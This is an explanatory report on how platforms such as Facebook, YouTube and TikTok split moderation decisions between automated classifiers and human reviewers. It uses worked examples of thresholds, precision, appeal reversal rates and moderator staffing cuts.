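# How Platforms, Newsrooms, Card Issuers and Hospitals Divide Decisions Between AI and Human Reviewers

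## How automated flags and human reviewers are combined

In tiered human oversight, software decides some cases alone and passes others to people, often through several levels of review. Social media companies use it to moderate posts, card issuers to stop fraudulent payments, and some hospitals to sort medical scans. In each case, items can arrive faster than the available staff can examine them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. If each reviewer looked at one post a minute, seven hours a day, every day of the month, together they would see roughly 0.3% of the posts.

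Software screens nearly everything, and the organisation has to choose which few items a person sees and when. The parts of such a system are easiest to follow in content moderation.

### From the score to the audit

A model scores each new post for how likely it is to be a violation. Payments are scored for fraud in the same way, and medical scans for disease. Rules that take little computing often run before the model. In *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection* (2023), Yan describes how Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, first blocks accounts that post faster than a human could, then checks posts against a large set of text patterns, and only after that uses a system that picks out likely spam. The scores are far from perfect. Winder, Marsden and Rotundo interviewed platforms and moderation vendors for *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems* (2023), a study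 for the British communications regulator Ofcom. These companies considered a model very successful when its accuracy measures approached 95%, and some used models whose measures were in the 70s.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one system that makes a prediction about a post and a separate one that deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. The action usually depends on whether the prediction score crosses a threshold. Many platforms use two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper one and leaves alone those that score below the lower one, and people review the rest. Others need only one threshold at a time. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two such cases. A post that users have reported goes to a moderator unless its score is high enough for automatic filtering. For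 new posts, which are much more numerous, the threshold determines which ones moderators can skip.

Every post above the lower threshold carries an automated flag, a mark that software puts on an item because it may need action. Posts at the top of the range get automatic action, which is a removal, decline, approval or clearance that no person reviews first. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company reserved automatic removal for posts with an "extremely high likelihood of violation". Meta still removes millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically, according to its *How technology detects violations*. Leaving a post up without human review is also an automatic action, and by far the most common one.

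The remaining flagged items wait in a review queue. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's queue and a simulator built for it. A user's report or a classifier's flag creates a "job", and two reports of the same post can create two jobs. The system sorts jobs by language, region and suspected violation, then sends them to reviewers with the matching skills in an order the platform chooses. The reviewer clears the post, passes it to a colleague or takes action. A review can take a few seconds or many minutes. The decision then becomes training data for the model, so unreviewed posts add nothing to it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes newer tools that use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can check an item against a written policy. In hard cases, these tools point the reviewer to the relevant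 clause and leave the decision to the reviewer.

Two checks come after the decision. An appeal is a request by the affected person for a second look, and the reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. An audit sample is a set of items that the organisation picks at random for people to check, to measure how often the system errs. It can include posts that nobody complained about. Winder and colleagues found that platforms commonly run such checks, though some of the smaller ones have enough staff to do so only once every few weeks or months. The researchers put "true" in quotation marks when writing about the results because moderators disagree with each other.

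Outsiders can rarely see whether software or a person handled a post. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) tried to infer this from the timing of moderation decisions on the social network Bluesky. Labels that appeared within seconds were probably automatic, while labels for threats and rudeness seemed to involve people more, as did takedowns. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because timing alone can't distinguish a human reviewer from software that runs in a slow overnight batch.

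### Precision, recall and base rate

Four fractions describe how well the flags work.

- Base rate = violating posts ÷ all posts
- Recall = violating posts that the model flags ÷ all violating posts
- False positive rate = harmless posts that the model flags ÷ all harmless posts
- Precision = violating posts that the model flags ÷ all posts that it flags

Precision matters most to the reviewer, because it is the share of the queue that deserves action. It depends on the other three:

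precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that much of the flagged content is harmless. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from measurement work at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. If 0.1% of content breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless content, about half of what it marks is harmless.

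Recall is the hardest of the four to measure because its denominator includes violations that nobody has found. Companies often publish a figure that looks similar. Meta reports that, for most types of violation, its technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before any user reports it. That figure leaves out violations that neither the software nor users find, so a platform could report 90% and still miss most of what breaks its rules.

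### A worked example

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 0.5%, or 50,000, break the rules. Its model catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the posts that follow the rules. It is realistic for violations to be rare. Makhijani and colleagues report that hate speech received 0.10% to 0.11% of Facebook views in late 2020.

The model flags 45,000 of the 50,000 violations. It also flags 1% of the 9,950,000 harmless posts, or 99,500. Its precision is therefore 45,000 ÷ 144,500, or 31%, which means that more than two in three flags are wrong. Catching every violation would raise precision only to 33%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 47%.

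If a reviewer spends one minute on each flagged post, they can check 420 posts in seven hours. To have people check every flag, the platform would need about 344 reviewers on duty every day.

If software removes the 30,000 highest-scored posts without human review, and 98% of them are violations, it takes down 29,400 violations and 600 harmless posts. The queue shrinks to 114,500 flags, and the platform needs about 273 reviewers. Of the posts still in the queue, 15,600 (13.6%) are violations.

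Automatic removal saves little labour relative to the share of violations it handles. It deals with 65% of the violations the model catches but only 21% of the flags, because most flags are false. It changes reviewers' work more than it changes staffing. A reviewer who used to see about 131 violations in a shift now sees 57, along with 363 harmless posts. Because more of the flags they review are wrong, reviewers have more opportunities to make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

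The arithmetic shows that violations in the queue become rarer. The queue also becomes harder to review, because the software takes the posts it can score with confidence, such as near-copies of material that reviewers have already judged. Meta describes the remaining posts as having unclear sentiment, complex language or images that depend on context. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example, since the same words can be a joke between friends. Some of the remaining posts will still be easy for a person to judge. But if the average check takes 75 seconds instead of 60, the platform needs about 341 reviewers, which eliminates nearly all of the saving.

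These staffing figures are also minimums, because they assume that a post is always waiting when a reviewer becomes free and that backlogs don't matter. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, moving an extra queue to a review centre raised the share of time its reviewers spent on jobs from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. A platform that wanted to keep its reviewers busy 96.4% of the time would need about 357 people for the original queue, not 344.

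### Where the person stands

A person can review an automated flag before the system acts on it, afterward, only when someone appeals, or only in audits. The table compares these options for the 30,000 highest-scored posts. It assumes that reviewers are always right, that one author in ten appeals, and that an audit samples 1,000 of the removed posts.

| Position of the person | Posts a person sees | Reviewers needed | What happens to the 600 harmless posts |
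|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 30,000 | 71 | All stay up |
| After the action | 30,000 | 71 | All come back, after a delay |
| Only on appeal | 3,000 | 7 | 60 come back |
| Only in audits | 1,000 | 2 or 3 | About 20 come to light |

Checking every removal afterwards takes exactly as much labour as checking beforehand, but the 29,400 violations disappear at once instead of staying visible while they await review. In practice, platforms check only some removals. According to Lykouris and Weng, who summarise two papers on Facebook's practice, a borderline post that the classifier has removed may still join the review queue, depending on its type, how many people have seen it and whether its score fell below a manually set threshold.

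Appeals save reviewers work because the affected person has to find the error. But the reversal rate on appeal is a poor measure of how often the software is wrong, because it depends on who appeals. If 2% of the software's decisions are wrong and one author in ten appeals regardless of guilt, the reversal rate is also 2%. If half of the wrongly treated authors appeal and the others still do so one time in ten, the reversal rate is 9%, even though the software is the same.

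An audit measures the error rate but corrects almost none of the errors. It is also poorly suited to finding violations that the model missed. In the worked example, 5,000 violations are among the more than 9.8 million posts that the model never flagged, so a random sample of 1,000 of those posts would contain, on average, about half a violation.

Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest handles this problem. Each day its system draws a sample that is more likely to include widely seen and high-scoring content, then weights the results to correct for that bias. In production, this increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for the same labelling budget. An LLM does most of the labelling and people check a random subset of its labels, whereas in a classic audit people check everything. Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, not to act against posts.

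Since the labeller itself makes mistakes, the team can apply a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the worked example, counting every flag as a violation would put the base rate at 1.445%, almost three times the true rate of 0.5%. The correction, (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), gives the true rate. It requires good estimates of recall and the false positive rate, which have to come from human checks.

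### Setting the thresholds

Where should the thresholds lie? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the basic rule. Let p be the probability that a post is a violation. Removing it costs, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal. Leaving it up costs p times the cost of a missed violation. If correct decisions cost nothing, the two are equal at

threshold = cost of a wrongful removal ÷ (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a missed violation)

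A platform that thinks the two errors equally bad should remove any post that is more than 50% likely to break its rules, while one that considers a wrongful removal 49 times as bad should wait until the likelihood reaches 98%. The threshold applies to each post separately. A batch with 98% precision on average, like the 30,000 above, will normally contain some posts well below 98%, so a platform that held the 49-to-1 view would automate fewer of the 30,000.

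The costs can differ from case to case, as Elkan shows with card payments. In his example, refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. It can therefore be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably genuine.

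Adding human review as a third option creates a second threshold. Suppose a review always gives the right answer and counts as a loss of 1 unit, while a wrongful removal counts as 50 and a missed violation as 20. Automatic removal then has a lower expected loss than review when p is above 98%, and leaving the post alone has a lower expected loss when p is below 5%. Human reviewers should see everything in between. This range widens at both ends if reviews become less burdensome or errors become more harmful.

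A score of 0.9 often does not mean a 90% chance, although all of this assumes that it does. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Performance Predictors* that earlier studies consistently find the confidence LLMs state in words to be badly calibrated. They trained a second, simpler model to predict when an LLM moderator was wrong, using the probabilities behind its answer, its stated confidence, and whether it had answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. They counted a human review as about 0.64 times as bad as an error.

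With GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on a set of English texts, the usual confidence measures sent 37% or 38% of items to people. The total cost was at least $132, more than the $127 for trusting the LLM on everything, because the measures sent people the wrong items. The trained predictor sent 16% to people and reduced the cost to $38. On a harder set of videos, its advantage over the simpler measures disappeared for some open models. The choice of costs also deserves some suspicion, because Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave, and that figure may not account for an author whose post is removed by mistake.

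Even when the costs are well chosen, the resulting thresholds may require more reviewers than the organisation has. Winder and colleagues point out that a company could widen its "unsure" band until people handled every doubtful case, but there are not enough moderators for that. Suppose the platform in the worked example employs 200 reviewers instead of 273. They can check 84,000 posts a day, which leaves 30,500 flagged posts unchecked. The platform can raise the lower threshold and ignore the least suspicious of these, or lower the upper threshold and remove more posts without review. Either way, it treats some posts differently only because it has fewer reviewers. Some Facebook users have had their reports go unreviewed for lack of capacity. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) quotes the message they received, which said that because of high volume, "we weren't able to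 review your report this time".

Volume and staffing also change by the hour, so a threshold that works on a quiet morning can send reviewers more posts than they can handle in the evening. Lykouris and Weng propose replacing fixed thresholds with a rule that compares two estimates for each post. The first is the expected harm from deciding without a reviewer, over the time people are likely to see the post. The second is the delay that reviewing it would add for the rest of the queue, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. A post goes to a reviewer only if the expected harm is larger.

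The rule also accounts for how much harm varies among posts of the same type. A type that is harmless on average but occasionally terrible may deserve a reviewer more than one that is always mildly borderline. In simulations where the number of reviewers dropped from nine to two for a fifth of the time, the rule did much better than five others that ignored queue length. The simulations assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

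## Removals on YouTube with and without human reviewers

YouTube uses a version of the two-threshold arrangement. Software scans each video as soon as someone tries to publish it. YouTube says the software may act alone when it is highly confident that a video breaks a rule. In most cases, it flags the video to a trained reviewer, and YouTube takes no action until the reviewer decides. If the uploader appeals, a person reviews the case.

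YouTube's enforcement FAQ gives two examples of what software removes without human review: spam that shows known signs of abuse, and new copies of videos that reviewers have already judged, which the software recognises by a digital fingerprint. When a user reports a video, YouTube acts only after a reviewer has checked it. Reviewers also apply an exception for videos with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. Software handles this exception badly because, as Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) notes, algorithms can't always tell terrorist propaganda from human rights footage.

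A wrong decision to remove a video can also lead to penalties against the uploader's channel. The first violation normally brings a warning, and later ones bring strikes. One strike stops the channel from posting for a week, a second stops it for two weeks, and a third within 90 days closes it.

Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, as it stood in March 2025, lists 9.46 million videos removed in one quarter. Software was the first to flag 9.13 million of them, or 96.5%. This headline figure counts videos that a reviewer watched and removed after software flagged them, as well as videos that no person ever saw, so it doesn't show how often software decides alone.

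### Helping reviewers find the violation

Reviewers have limited time to check each video against a rulebook of hundreds of specific violations. They can easily miss a few seconds of violence in an hour of footage, and two reviewers who watch different parts may reach different decisions. To address this, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, in *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (2022), tested giving reviewers at Google hints from a model. The model scored every short stretch of a video for possible violations, and the reviewing tool displayed the results.

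The researchers built two versions. The first drew the scores as a line graph along the video's timeline, so that a reviewer could jump to a peak. It covered seven policies, because more lines would have cluttered the screen. The second marked specific segments, which the reviewer could accept or reject, and covered 18 policies. The researchers set its threshold to catch as many violations as possible while keeping at least 40% of the hints correct. They allowed many false hints because a person would check them.

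One expert and two ordinary reviewers judged each video independently, and the expert's decision counted as correct. The graph improved the precision and recall of the ordinary reviewers' decisions, and the marked segments improved them further. The graph also cut review time by 20% on violating videos longer than 30 minutes. Reviews with marked segments took 3% longer than reviews with the graph, but reviewers recorded 24% more violating segments per video.

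Hints like these could encourage automation bias, but Deodhar and colleagues saw little sign of it. Reviewers accepted 35% of the hints, close to the 40% expected to be correct at the chosen threshold, and 56% of the violating segments they submitted didn't overlap with any hint. These figures are encouraging but limited evidence, since a reviewer who accepted 35% of hints at random would produce the same acceptance rate. Stronger evidence is that final decisions moved closer to those of experts, who had more time and looked beyond the hints.

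### Spring 2020

In March 2020 YouTube began sending many of its reviewers home because of Covid-19. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could have limited enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violations online. It chose instead to let software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them would be harmless.

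April to June was the first full quarter under this policy. The removal figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020), and the appeal and reinstatement figures come from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
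|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube wrote that it had removed "more than double" the previous quarter's number of videos, but the 6.1 million figure makes the increase 87%. Either the wording was imprecise or the company was using a different count. The rest of its account fits the table. Appeals and the share of them that succeeded both about doubled, so the number of reinstated videos almost quadrupled.

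YouTube said it had accepted lower accuracy in removing videos for violent extremism and child safety, the areas where it lowered its standards most. Removals in those areas more than tripled. Some of the removed videos were dares or challenges that people had posted innocently. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, child safety became the largest category, with 3.8 million removals.

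The company also withheld strikes for videos that software removed without human review, unless it had very high confidence that they broke the rules. This was sensible because a wrongful removal does less damage if it doesn't also push a channel towards closure, and under Elkan's rule a less harmful error justifies a lower threshold for removal. YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, in effect moving part of its human review from before the removal to after a complaint.

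By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that machines couldn't be as precise as people and that the company had decided to err on the side of protecting users. He said YouTube needed human evaluators most for nuanced decisions, such as those on hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Tubefilter noted that YouTube had earlier said it had roughly 10,000 reviewers.

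### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Because a reversal rate depends on who appeals, the 50% doesn't mean that software was wrong half the time. It describes fewer than 3% of the removed videos. Let e be the share of removals that were wrong, w the chance that an uploader appeals a wrongful removal, and r the chance that an uploader appeals a correct one. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

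reversal rate = (e × w) ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

YouTube published enough to work out e × w, which is the 1.4% of removals that it reinstated, and (1 − e) × r, which is the 1.4% whose appeals failed. It published nothing that separates e from w. Very different error rates therefore fit the same figures for April to June 2020:

| Share of removals that were wrong | Wrongly removed videos | Wrongly treated uploaders who appealed | Other uploaders who appealed |
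|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 161,000 | 100% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 570,000 | 28% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.3 million | 7% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 5.7 million | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The top row is the minimum error rate, and it would be the true rate only if every wrongly treated uploader had appealed. The bottom row is close to the maximum, as long as people whose videos broke no rule are at least as likely to appeal as people whose videos broke one. That seems a safe assumption for most uploaders, though perhaps not for spammers who contest everything. Based on appeals alone, then, the error rate is between 1.4% and about 50%.

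The true rate was probably well above the floor. Axios reported that 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had ten or fewer, so many uploaders had little cause to appeal. YouTube's decision to withhold strikes gave them one less reason to do so. YouTube also said that every quarter its reviewers clear "millions of videos" that software has flagged, and in spring 2020 many such videos had no reviewer to clear them. If software had removed one million of them, the error rate would have been about 9%, six times the floor. The one million figure is only an illustration, because YouTube didn't say how many of these videos it removed.

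The figures show how much error changed between the two quarters better than they show its level in either. If uploaders whose videos were wrongly removed were equally likely to appeal in both quarters, the error rate slightly more than doubled and the number of wrongful removals almost quadrupled, whatever the starting level. If withholding strikes made these uploaders less likely to appeal, the true increases were larger.

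This was a natural experiment, a change not made for research that still allows a before-and-after comparison. But YouTube widened its automatic removals at the same time as it lost reviewers, and the pandemic may have changed what people uploaded, so the doubling can't be attributed to the missing reviewers alone. A platform that lost its reviewers but kept its thresholds would have made fewer wrongful removals and missed more violations than YouTube did.

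YouTube's regular audit couldn't show how often the company wrongly removed videos. YouTube draws a random sample of views, has people review the videos, and publishes the share of views that went to violating videos, which it calls the violative view rate. This rate covers violations that stayed online long enough for someone to see them, but not harmless videos that YouTube took down. The audit was also short of reviewers. YouTube says it couldn't review all the samples in the last two weeks of March 2020 and the first two of April, so part of that data may not be representative. To find the rate of wrongful removals, the company would have needed to audit a sample of the removed videos.

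A reversal rate can be far higher than the share of actions that a company overturns, as figures from another Google service show. Google reported that in the first half of 2025, sellers and other users in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of the automated actions on Google Shopping. Of the appeals that Google closed, 71% succeeded, but these overturned fewer than 0.05% of all actions.

Removal counts are also a poor sign of how much people review. YouTube removed 5.6 million videos in the last quarter of 2022, according to YouTube (2023). It removed more than 20.7 million in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*, an average of over 10 million a quarter. That is close to the record of spring 2020, although YouTube had brought reviewers back long before.

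### The channel terminations of 2025

In late 2025 the argument over automation shifted to YouTube's termination of whole channels, which removes every video on them. In the quarter with 9.46 million individual removals, Google also counted 4.8 million terminated channels, 87% of them for spam. Those terminations removed 54.2 million videos, nearly six times as many as were removed individually.

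Glaze (2025), in *YouTube responds to AI concerns as 12 million channels terminated in 2025*, reported that YouTube had closed the channel of Nani Josh, an animator with more than 650,000 subscribers, for spam. Josh noted that YouTube had terminated over 12 million channels between January and September and asked whether each had received a fair human review. YouTube replied that it had terminated 20.5 million in the last quarter of 2023 alone and that one fraudulent account can own hundreds of channels. It attributed the most recent quarter's terminations to a financial scam from Southeast Asia. It also said that human reviewers had correctly closed Josh's channel.

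YouTube is right that the total proves little. Twelve million terminations in nine months is an average of 4 million a quarter, fewer than in the quarter above. Automated moderation wasn't new either, since software had first flagged 95% of the videos that YouTube removed in spring 2020. But because the total includes many mass-produced spam accounts, it doesn't show that established creators are safe from mistaken terminations. If 0.1% of the terminations were mistakes, that would be 12,000 channels, and the rate could be much higher among channels with a real audience. Creator Handbook, a site for video makers, noted that YouTube gave no figure for how many terminations it overturns.

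One documented mistake involved the technology YouTuber Enderman, who had about 350,000 subscribers and said that an automated system had closed the channel after linking it to an unrelated banned account. YouTube restored it on 4 November 2025, according to Sportskeeda's *Why was Enderman's YouTube channel removed?* YouTube bars anyone whose channel it has terminated from running another, and it uses both software and people to find related channels. If the link is wrong, a reviewer could watch every video on the channel and find nothing that explains the termination.

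Creators also doubted that people were reading their appeals. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* collected accounts of appeals rejected in generic language within hours or minutes, and of channels that YouTube restored only after their owners' posts on X attracted attention. EU users can also go to outside dispute bodies, but one of these could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes because the company sent it no content, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025).

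YouTube answered on 13 November. According to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land, YouTube said its staff had rechecked hundreds of cases from social media, upheld the vast majority, overturned a handful and found no bugs. Each termination allows one appeal, within a year. Anyone who appeals again gets an automatic message that refers to the earlier decision.

That automatic message could explain some of the instant rejections, but not those of first appeals. A person may still have been involved in a quick reply, because a trained reviewer can judge an obvious spam channel in seconds. It is harder to believe that anyone carefully reviewed a channel with years of videos in a few minutes. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that YouTube had admitted using AI to help process appeals. A person could still be making the final decision, or just approving whatever the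 software suggests.

The recheck doesn't settle the matter either, because its cases came from people who had complained in public and YouTube was judging its own decisions. The resulting reversal rate has the same weakness as the one from 2020. In December, PPC Land reported further cases in which human reviewers had reversed automated terminations hours or days later. Mohan, by then YouTube's chief executive, nevertheless said the company would expand its use of AI in moderation.

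### Accuracy and staffing in the EU reports

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires Google to publish figures on appeals, accuracy and staff. For the first half of 2025, Google reported that YouTube had reversed 247,357 decisions after complaints from within the EU and upheld 193,764, a reversal rate of 56%. Most of the reversals concerned limits on what a video could earn, not removals, so although the rate is higher than in spring 2020, it does not necessarily mean that removal decisions were worse. YouTube says that it upholds most of the channel terminations that creators appeal.

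The accuracy figures for the second half of 2025 require even more caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares what eight platforms submitted. YouTube reported 98.92% accuracy, 86.35% precision and 0.15% recall for automated moderation of users' content.

The three numbers imply that about 1.1% of the items were violations. In a batch of one million, about 10,800 would be violations. The software would flag 16 of them, along with two or three harmless items. A system that never flagged anything would also be 98.9% accurate, so accuracy barely measures how well a system finds violations this rare.

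The recall figure can't cover everything that YouTube's software catches. If the 20.7 million videos that the company removed in that half-year were only 0.15% of all violating videos, the total would have been nearly 14 billion, or about 100 for every hour of video uploaded at YouTube's stated rate of 500 hours a minute. The figure probably covers something much narrower, or is a mistake. The precision figure, which would mean that about one automated flag in seven was wrong, is more plausible, but it is also somewhat doubtful because it comes from the same submission.

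Trujillo and colleagues found other problems with YouTube's data. The company broke its accuracy figures down by country, although the rules ask for language. It also reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the EU's public database, which should contain the same actions, held about 170,000. YouTube attributed a much larger share of these actions to automation in its report than in the database, so estimates of how often its software acts alone depend on the source.

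At the end of June 2025, YouTube had the equivalent of more than 8,600 full-time moderators worldwide, according to Google. The 2020 figure of roughly 10,000 may have counted people rather than full-time equivalents, so the difference isn't firm evidence of a cut. Coverage of the EU's languages was uneven. In the first half of 2025, 246 people reviewed at least ten videos in German, three did so in Irish and none in Maltese. A further 6,908 reviewed material for which language doesn't matter, such as adult content. For the second half of the year, YouTube reported 6,024 people in that last group, a fall of 13%, and gave no explanation.

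## Automated removal and moderator cuts at TikTok

TikTok, ByteDance's short-video app, counts automatic removals separately, while YouTube's headline figure combines them with videos that a reviewer removed after a flag. Automatic removals made up 97.4% of the videos TikTok removed worldwide in April to June 2026, its highest share so far, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*. Since 2024 the company has cut hundreds of jobs in its video review teams. TikTok says that better software improves safety, while unions and former moderators say the software isn't ready.

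### From upload to human review

Software checks every TikTok video at upload. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* lists keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio among the signals the software uses. If the software finds nothing, the video can be watched. If it finds a possible violation, it removes the video when its confidence is high and otherwise sends the video to a moderator. TikTok reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations and gives nudity and youth safety as examples. Youth safety is a surprising example, because YouTube's removals in that area in 2020 included dares that people had posted innocently.

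Moderators get the cases that depend on context, such as misinformation and bullying. TikTok says software may struggle, for example, to tell a bottle of kombucha from alcohol, or a religious symbol from an extremist logo (The Korea Times, *Inside TikTok's transparency center*, 2026). To speed up these reviews, another tool marks suspicious objects, such as weapons, in video frames.

If a user reports a video that passed the first check, or the video becomes popular, the software may send it to a moderator. TikTok doesn't say how many views trigger this review. A video that the software misses may therefore never get a human review if few people watch it and nobody reports it. Moderators also decide appeals against removals.

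TikTok's focus on popular videos follows from how it ranks its enforcement aims. In a post, TikTok (2023) listed them in order: removing the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and violent extremism, as fast as possible; reducing total views of violating videos; and being accurate and fair to creators. Reviewing popular videos serves the second aim well, but it does little for the users who see a harmful video that few others watch.

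TikTok has a separate process for suspected misinformation, which Alistair Law, a TikTok policy director, described to British MPs at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). When TikTok refers a video to outside fact-checkers, it stops recommending the video until they finish. It then restores the video, removes it or, if the checkers can't reach a verdict, leaves it up without recommending it. This limits the harm from a slow human review, because few people see the video in the meantime.

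### How the automated share rose

TikTok's *Publishing our third transparency report on content moderation in Europe* (2024) reported more than 22 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2024. The company put the automated share at 80% that year and over 85% in 2025. For July to December 2025, it reported about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them by software with no prior human review. It also reported that 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

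The 93.8% isn't comparable with the earlier figures because the later total includes comments for the first time. TikTok (2025) counted only 27.8 million removals in the previous six months. If removals of everything except comments had stayed at 27.8 million, with 85% automated, and software had removed 97% of the deleted comments without review, the combined automated share would be about 94%, even though nothing had changed for videos.

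TikTok's global reports give a cleaner series because they count videos separately. The table uses figures from Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and ARY News' *TikTok Releases Q1 2026 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2026), and from allAfrica for the last quarter. The third and fourth columns are calculated from these figures.

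| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed other than by automation | Automated share | Removals as a share of uploads | Videos reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 204.5 million | 17.9 million | 91.2% | 0.7% | 9.0 million |
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 22.7 million | 87.0% | 0.5% | 8.4 million |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 6.0 million | 96.7% | 0.5% | 8.8 million |
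| April–June 2026 | 188.3 million | 5.0 million | 97.4% | 0.4% | 6.3 million |

The automated share of removals rose unevenly. It fell at the end of 2025, then jumped by almost ten percentage points in one quarter, when removals outside the automated system dropped by nearly 75%.

### Where TikTok cut jobs

TikTok began cutting moderators in 2024, in Malaysia and the UK. In 2025 it extended the cuts to Berlin and put more than 400 London jobs at risk in trust and safety, the industry's term for writing and enforcing platform rules. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* reports that TikTok removed entire moderation teams in Berlin and the Netherlands.

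According to Channel 103, Sky News understood that agency workers in other countries, rather than software, would replace some of the London moderators. Wootton-Cane's *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out* reports that TikTok announced the London cuts on 22 August 2025, a week before staff were due to vote on forming a union. Two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter alleging unfair dismissal for trying to unionise, and the company called their claims "baseless".

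TikTok made another round of cuts in July 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reported cuts to the Singapore trust and safety team, whose size TikTok didn't disclose, and further layoffs in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. The Indonesian jobs were in the technology unit of the online marketplace Tokopedia, so those layoffs are weak evidence about moderation.

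TikTok planned a net loss of about 300 jobs in Dublin, its European hub for trust and safety. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that the company would create 320 new jobs, which implies that about 620 existing jobs would go. NDTV Profit's *TikTok Confirms Indonesia Layoffs, Plans 300 Job Cuts In Dublin* (2026) says the plan mainly affected AI data services and operations, and would move some quality assurance work to other hubs. If that work includes rechecking moderation decisions, the reorganisation affects people who could tell TikTok how often its software is wrong. The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026) reported that the company was planning further Dublin layoffs by mid-September.

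Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, calculates that TikTok's moderators for the EU fell by a net 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in its latest EU report, which runs to mid-2026. Most of the fall came in 2025, since the total was still 5,807 in December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, and it rose by 64 in the first half of 2026. These figures don't include the later Dublin cuts. TikTok's EU users grew from 150 million in 2024 to 189 million now, and it has gone from one moderator per 24,000 users to one per 51,000.

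The totals don't show gaps between languages. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had fewer moderators for English, French and German than before, and none for Maltese or Irish. In its first EU report, TikTok (2023) had said that its moderators covered at least one official language of every member state. Both can be true, because English is an official language in Malta and Ireland. TikTok assigns videos to moderators by language rather than region, according to TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor*, so cutting moderators in one office can affect speakers of their languages anywhere.

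### The case for the software and the case against it

TikTok argues that software is faster and more consistent than people, and that it spares moderators from watching distressing videos. The evidence for speed looks good. In a letter to the committee, TikTok (2026) reported that of the videos it removed for misinformation in the last quarter of 2025, it took down 93.7% within 24 hours, up from 87.8% a year earlier. The share it removed before anyone had watched them rose from 80.1% to 93%. But both figures cover only the misinformation that TikTok removed, so they would also improve if moderators caught fewer of the violations that take longer to find.

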